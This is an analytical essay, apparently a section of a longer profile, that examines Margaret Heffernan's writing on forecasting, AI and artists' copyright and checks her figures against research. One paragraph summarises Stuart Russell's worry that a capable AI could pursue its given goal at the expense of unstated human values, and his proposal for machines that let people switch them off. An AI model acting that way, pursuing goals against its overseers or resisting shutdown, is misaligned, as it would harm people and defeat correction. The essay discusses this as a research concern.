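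The Human Genome Project shows how hard such cases are to judge. Public laboratories around the world shared their data while Craig Venter's company, Celera, ran a rival project. John Sulston told Heffernan that the race had made the work neither faster nor cheaper. As a leader of the public effort, he was in a position to know, but he was also one of the competitors. *A Bigger Prize* was co-winner of the 2015 Transmission Prize, according to its American publisher's page.

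Heffernan's *Beyond Measure* (2015), a 128-page book from TED, the conference organisation, supplies some of the missing advice. She argues that a company's culture comes from small habits of speaking, listening and arguing, so anyone from the chief executive to the janitor can start to change it. Her evidence is mostly anecdotes about companies. In one, according to the publisher's description, an organisation introduced a short coffee break and raised its revenue by $15 million. The idea is that people who know each other are more willing to ask for help.

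The story closely matches one Alex Pentland of MIT told in *Harvard Business Review* in 2012, about a bank that let its call-centre teams take their breaks together. If the two are the same, the $15 million was a manager's forecast of yearly productivity gains, not revenue the bank had already earned.

Heffernan's *More Than A Dream* (2016) returns to the subject of women, this time as a history of ideas. It is a signed, limited edition of a lecture she gave for the Bristol Festival of Ideas, in a series commemorating Coleridge's radical lectures in the city in 1795. She traces feminist thought through the lives and writing of three women, from Mary Wollstonecraft, who argued in the 1790s that women should have the same education as men, through Charlotte Perkins Gilman to Shulamith Firestone. She concludes that women want reason, friendship, equality and freedom, for their children as well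 as themselves.

This small edition explains most of the confusion about how many books Heffernan has written. The menu on her website lists eight titles, including *More Than A Dream*, while her biography there gives seven, evidently leaving it out. Biographies that give six, such as the one from Merryck & Co., also predate *Embracing Uncertainty* (2025). Seven is the sensible figure for full-length books, if *How She Does It* and *Women on Top* count as one.

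### Broadcasting, teaching and advice

Heffernan kept working in broadcasting after she became an author. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the BBC had broadcast four of her plays by 2015, including one about Enron. *Changing the Rules*, her Radio 4 documentary on women entrepreneurs, won the 2008 Prowess Media Award. She also appeared in *The Secret Millionaire*, a television series in which wealthy people went undercover in poor communities and then gave money away.

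Her TED talks probably reached far more people than her books did. The first three were "Dare to Disagree" (June 2012), "The Dangers of Wilful Blindness" (March 2013) and "Why it's time to forget the pecking order at work" (May 2015), as listed in Heffernan's *Videos*. The first two drew on *Wilful Blindness* and the third on *A Bigger Prize*. According to her website, the total audience for her TED talks is more than fifteen million.

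She has lectured on the MBA course at Bath. The University of Bath's *Honorary graduates 2010 to 2019* confirms the date of her honorary doctorate, which is in business administration. Her start date as Professor of Practice is less clear. The University of Bath's *Professors of Practice appointed* describes the role as new and introduces two holders, who were to start in July and September 2017. Heffernan was not one of them, so she was probably appointed later. She had the post by 2023, when Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management thinkers, included it in her profile.

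Thinkers50 (2023) also announced her as a new member of its Hall of Fame on 28 August 2023. Some biographies date this to 2021 and others, such as Scaling Up's *Dr. Margaret Heffernan*, to 2024, but she is in neither Thinkers50's list for 2021 nor the 2024 list in London Business School's *LBS's Lynda Gratton joins Thinkers50 Hall of Fame* (2024). The founders and their advisers choose the members, so the honour reflects her standing in the management world more than any test of her ideas.

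Besides mentoring chief executives, she is lead faculty for a leadership programme at the Forward Institute. According to her website, she also advised Louise Casey's review of culture and standards in the Metropolitan Police and the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse under Alexis Jay. Both examined institutions where people had missed or kept quiet about serious wrongdoing, so they may have wanted her advice because of *Wilful Blindness*. She does not describe what she told them, and there is no independent account of whether either inquiry used it.

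## What has she said about forecasting and AI since Uncharted?

*Uncharted* (2020) is about how badly people predict the future and what organisations should do about it. Managers learn to forecast, plan and execute, which Heffernan calls a three-legged stool in an interview with Bryant (2021), *Our Mental Models For Trying To Forecast The Future Just Don’t Work*. If the forecast is wrong, the plan is wrong too, however well people carry it out. She got the idea for the book when people kept asking her how the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election would turn out, as if someone already knew.

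Heffernan argues that forecasts fail because much of the world is complex, not just complicated. A complicated system may have many parts, but the same causes keep producing the same effects, so managers can predict it and make it efficient. In a complex system, patterns repeat irregularly, small changes can have huge effects, and expertise soon goes out of date. Her example in Anderson's *Margaret Heffernan on acting in times of uncertainty* (2021) is air travel. Checking in passengers and serving meals involves several companies but goes much the same way every day. A plane in flight may hit a bird or a storm, so manufacturers give it more engines and operating systems than it needs.

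Efficiency removes that kind of spare capacity. Heffernan argued this in a July 2019 TED talk, *The Human Skills We Need in an Unpredictable World*, before the book came out. She described an American supermarket chain that had replaced its meat, vegetable and bakery teams with software that gave each employee one task at a time. This worked until a customer dropped a box of eggs, or the local high school told everyone to bring in a coconut the next day.

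She recommends experiments instead. Jos de Blok, a Dutch nurse, let home-care nurses decide what each patient needed. They had previously followed a schedule timed to the minute. By Heffernan's account, patients got better in half the time and costs fell by 30 per cent. De Blok tried something similar with the fire service, but it failed.

Heffernan recommends preparing for epidemics because nobody can run an experiment on one in advance. She told Aviva Investors (2020) that epidemics are "generally certain but specifically ambiguous", meaning there will be more, but nobody knows when, where or of what disease. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was therefore developing several vaccines, knowing it would never use some of them. Companies can do something similar by writing a few plausible scenarios and asking, for each, what they would wish they had already started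 doing.

### The pandemic as a test

Heffernan wrote *Uncharted* in 2019, as Dialogue Review pointed out, and it appeared just as the coronavirus was spreading. By the end of February 2020 she had published two articles applying its argument to the outbreak. The argument fit well because many health systems had few spare beds and little spare equipment, and CEPI's chief executive had told her before the pandemic that beta coronaviruses had "pandemic potential".

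But his warning was also a kind of forecast. CEPI could not prepare for every disease, so it had to judge which were most likely to spread. Aircraft engineers also decide how many spare systems a plane needs by estimating how often each one fails. Preparing means giving up on predicting particular events, but it still requires knowing roughly how likely each kind is.

A psychology researcher who reviewed *Uncharted* for UnHerd thought Heffernan "overeggs things" when she says the future is unknowable. He noted that she also praises "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at estimating probabilities, and that one of them had predicted American Covid-19 cases and deaths more accurately than a panel of 30 disease experts.

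Heffernan also told Aviva Investors that Britain and the United States had pandemic plans but had overlooked them, left them unfunded or, in the American case, disbanded them. Those governments had an adequate forecast and didn't act on it, which is closer to wilful blindness than to a failure of prediction.

### Where the 400 days come from

Heffernan often gives a figure for how far ahead people can forecast. She told Bryant that the most rigorous forecasters can see about 400 days ahead, and everyone else probably about 150. She credited "early research" by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did most to make forecasting a subject of experiments.

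Tetlock's early research doesn't contain that limit. It began in the 1980s and mostly covered experts' forecasts of events one to five years away. The forecasts were less accurate for more distant events, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that accuracy fell by less than he had assumed from others' descriptions of the results.

Her numbers look more like those from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and named the best 2 per cent each year superforecasters. An unpublished report from the project measured, roughly, how often people gave a probability of more than 50 per cent to the outcome that happened. Ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as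 they did at 125 days, according to a footnote by Muehlhauser reproduced in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of his article.

So 400 days is probably about where the project's data ended, not where good forecasters stopped being accurate. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the questions generally ran for less than a year. Heffernan is right that superforecasters and ordinary forecasters differed a lot. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But the research doesn't show when either group's forecasts become useless.

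How far ahead people can forecast depends on the question, so no single limit applies to everything. A university can estimate how many eighteen-year-olds there will be in ten years much better than it can predict who will be education minister. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The samples were small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. They also wrote that Tetlock's early work had not shown that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile.

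Tetlock has also been pessimistic about long forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". A company therefore has good reason to distrust a five-year forecast of an election or a recession. But these studies don't support Heffernan's further claim, in *Margaret Heffernan on embracing uncertainty* (2025), that the window for accurate prediction "has shrunk", because none of them compares forecasters from different periods.

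### Can AI forecast complex events?

In 2021 Heffernan told Bryant that AI "won't help" in complex systems, because it learns from historical data and cannot detect patterns that have not yet emerged. That view was reasonable then and held up for several years. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus scored 20 points per question lower than its team of professional forecasters.

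Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from luck. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own test. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

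Politics and economics are complex by Heffernan's definition, so she was wrong to say that AI can't help there. If superforecasters are worth consulting, as she says they are, so is software that matches them at a fraction of the price. The results don't disprove her forecast horizon, though, because contests that run every few months have to use questions that settle within months.

They also leave out the questions managers most need answered. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, such as whether a rival will cut its prices, but that its skill at conditional ones is not yet established. An example of a conditional question is how much more likely the rival is to cut its prices if we cut ours first.

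### What she learned from artists

If a company can't rely on forecasts to decide what to do, it needs people who can act without them. Chief executives Heffernan worked with complained that their well-qualified recruits followed instructions well but had no ideas. She had also worked for years with people who had ideas all the time, and she wrote *Embracing Uncertainty* (2025) about them. In *How to Lead and Thrive in an Unpredictable World*, an episode of the Leading People podcast, she said she first made the argument in a chapter of *Uncharted* that her American editor suggested dropping.

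She spent two years interviewing artists, writers and musicians. She found that they start work before anyone asks them to, seek out what they don't know because that is where discoveries come from, and throw most of their ideas away. She wants to correct the stereotype of the flaky artist, since exhibitions have to open on time and television programmes have to air on time.

How companies should apply this is less clear. Some of her best suggestions come from business. The manufacturer W. L. Gore asks of any new idea whether it is real, whether it matters and whether the company can win. Other companies set aside 15 per cent of their expected profit for new projects, which is sensible but still depends on a forecast of that profit.

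Artists may also be a poor model of how to thrive. The Earl of Clancarty told the House of Lords that the share of authors who earned all their income from writing fell from 40 per cent in 2006 to 19 per cent in 2022 (Hansard, *Data Use and Access Bill*, 2025). People who stay in such work must tolerate uncertainty unusually well, and most of those who couldn't bear it have left, so interviews with the people who stayed can't show whether making art taught them to live with it.

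### "Artificial stupidity"

Heffernan's fullest statement on AI is *Artificial stupidity*, a 2025 essay for company directors in Director Magazine. She is less hostile to AI in it than the title suggests. She says AI is already speeding up drug development because it can pick out promising molecules, predict how they will interact with proteins and suggest new uses for existing drugs. Biology is about as complex as systems get, so this is a real change from her earlier "won't help". She also praises Apple for finding a recyclable aluminium alloy that halved a laptop's carbon footprint, though she doesn't explain what part AI played. She thinks AI's value comes from using data that competitors don't have to answer specific questions.

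Heffernan says most companies use AI for the wrong things, such as customer service chatbots that customers hate. She worries more that people lose the skills they hand over to AI. A colleague who lacked confidence had AI draft his introduction of a speaker, and the text was functional but had nothing of himself in it. Heffernan is happy to let her phone remember her children's numbers, but she doesn't want to outsource writing because she believes "writing is thinking".

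There is stronger evidence than one anecdote. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it suggests that even experts can get worse at a skill they have long practised.

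Accountability is a related problem, because a manager cannot give the reasons for a choice that software made. Heffernan's test of a good decision is whether people who disagree with it can understand the reasons. She had raised the problem earlier with Aubrey, in *How to Thrive in Uncharted Times*, when discussing algorithms that help decide who gets parole or which children are at risk. When such a system makes a mistake, nobody can find out why, partly because the company that sells it treats its workings as a trade secret.

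She thinks the size of the technology companies makes all this more dangerous, because near-monopolies with political influence face little restraint. She calls the claim that AI's spread is inevitable "propaganda", since people who believe it stop asking whether they want the technology. This is her best use of the argument in *Uncharted*, because a prediction can serve the person making it by discouraging resistance. But a salesman's interest in a prediction is only a good reason to check it and isn't evidence that it is false.

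Heffernan relies on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, when she discusses the fear that AI will escape human control. Russell worries that a capable machine will achieve exactly the goal we give it, at the expense of something we forgot to mention, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and his food did too. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let us switch them off. Heffernan doesn't mention this proposal, though it suits her theme of uncertainty. She admires him instead for bringing lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and philosophers together to think about the consequences.

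She also suggests treating AI like a new drug and testing it for harmful effects before releasing it to the public. Drug trials are staged experiments, starting with a few people and stopping if something goes wrong, so the idea fits her advice on complex systems. But AI is harder to test this way than a drug, which is a fixed compound for a named illness, because developers keep changing their models and people use them for things nobody tested.

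### Checking her numbers

The essay's economic case against AI is weaker. Heffernan cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks, measured by value, that he thought AI would profitably take over (4.6 per cent) by the average cost saving he expected on those tasks (14.4 per cent).

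The productivity statistics available by late 2026 cannot confirm or refute his estimate. It comes to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and productivity growth routinely varies by much more than that for other reasons. His inputs now look low, though. He thought 0.53 per cent more realistic because the early studies had covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. (Heffernan instead attributes the lower figure to the difficulty of developing AI.) Since then AI has caught up with expert forecasters and, as de Neufville notes, solved important open problems in mathematics. Companies may still be slow to turn such abilities into output, so he could yet be right about the total.

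On the podcast she cited the economist Paul Krugman's rough estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to GDP, and compared this to investing billions "for a 1% return". A 1 per cent gain in GDP is different from a 1 per cent return on investment. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, and whether that is a good return depends on how much was invested.

Her essay also says that data centres could use up to 21 per cent of the world's energy by 2030. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that they would use just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity, which is only part of its energy. She warns that AI may not get cheaper quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT's had fallen more than 280-fold in about two years, though companies were spending enormous sums to build better ones.

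By her own rule, she shouldn't rely on most of these figures. In the same essay, she calls predictions of job losses "notoriously unreliable" but uses a ten-year productivity forecast to argue that AI may not be worth the trouble.

### Artists, copyright and the opt-out

Heffernan's dispute with technology companies over artists' pay began before ChatGPT. As chair of DACS, she called for a levy on devices in *An artists’ levy on tech would solve the UK’s copyright issue* (2021). She argued that people copy artists' work onto phones and computers without paying, and that 44 countries already compensated artists through a charge on such devices. The proposed British version, the Smart Fund, would pay most of the money as royalties through societies such as DACS and spend some on cultural projects. Its backers proposed a levy of 1 to 3 per cent of a device's price, which could raise up to £300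 million a year, according to 9to5Mac.

The trade body techUK called the proposed gadget levy "an arbitrary tax on consumers", according to Slashdot's *Stars Call for 'Gadget Levy' To Fund UK Creatives* (2021). Heffernan said it was not a tax, but someone who bought a laptop for spreadsheets would presumably pay it too. UnHerd (2024) called DACS a little self-serving for wanting a levy it would help to distribute, and doubted that struggling artists would receive much of the money.

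In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It preferred to let developers train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner opted out. In *Consultation on copyright*, Heffernan compared training on artists' work without permission to "automating shop lifting" and asked for compulsory licences instead. She listed doing nothing, requiring licences and the opt-out as the options. She left out the consultation's fourth option, which would have let developers use everything with no opt-out, and this made the government's preference look like the most extreme choice.

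Her best argument is that an opt-out would make artists act to keep copyright protection, which they now get automatically when they create a work. Heffernan says nobody has shown a workable way for them to do this. A photographer can mark the pictures on her own website, for example, but not the copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

The shoplifting comparison is weaker. A shop loses what a thief takes, while an artist whose work is used for training keeps the work and loses a fee, and perhaps later commissions. The comparison also depends on the training being illegal, which varies partly with where it happens. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in 2025 because it could not show that the company had trained its model in Britain.

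The government argued that unclear law was holding back both industries. It said an opt-out, combined with rules making developers disclose what they used, would give artists more control than they had in practice. These changes would also have brought Britain closer to the European Union's rules. Developers wanted to avoid negotiating with millions of owners, and could train abroad if Britain made them negotiate. By Heffernan's account, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would be a disaster if young people had to leave the country to work in technology. The music executive Robin Millar, in *Artists, pop stars, musicians, lend me your ears*, compared a ban on training to the music industry's failed attempt to outlaw home taping in the 1980s, and argued for a levy.

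In Transforming Society's *AI vs artists* (2025), Heffernan calls the choice between AI and artists a false one, and she points out on the podcast that the *Financial Times* already licenses its articles to the maker of ChatGPT. That shows licensing is possible for a big newspaper with its own archive and lawyers. A single illustrator would need an organisation such as DACS to negotiate for her, so compulsory licences would give DACS more work, as the levy would have. Heffernan is less careful about the harm to date. She says in two articles that jobs creating images fell by 35 per cent, but gives the period as the eighteen months to July 2023 in one and "just seven months" in the other.

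Parliament put off the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, did not include the opt-out, compulsory licences or a Smart Fund, although some members of the Lords had pressed for the fund. The Act gave ministers nine months to report on copyright and AI. Most respondents to the consultation had wanted licences in every case. By March 2026, when the report was due, ministers no longer described the opt-out as their preferred option, but they had not committed to licences either.
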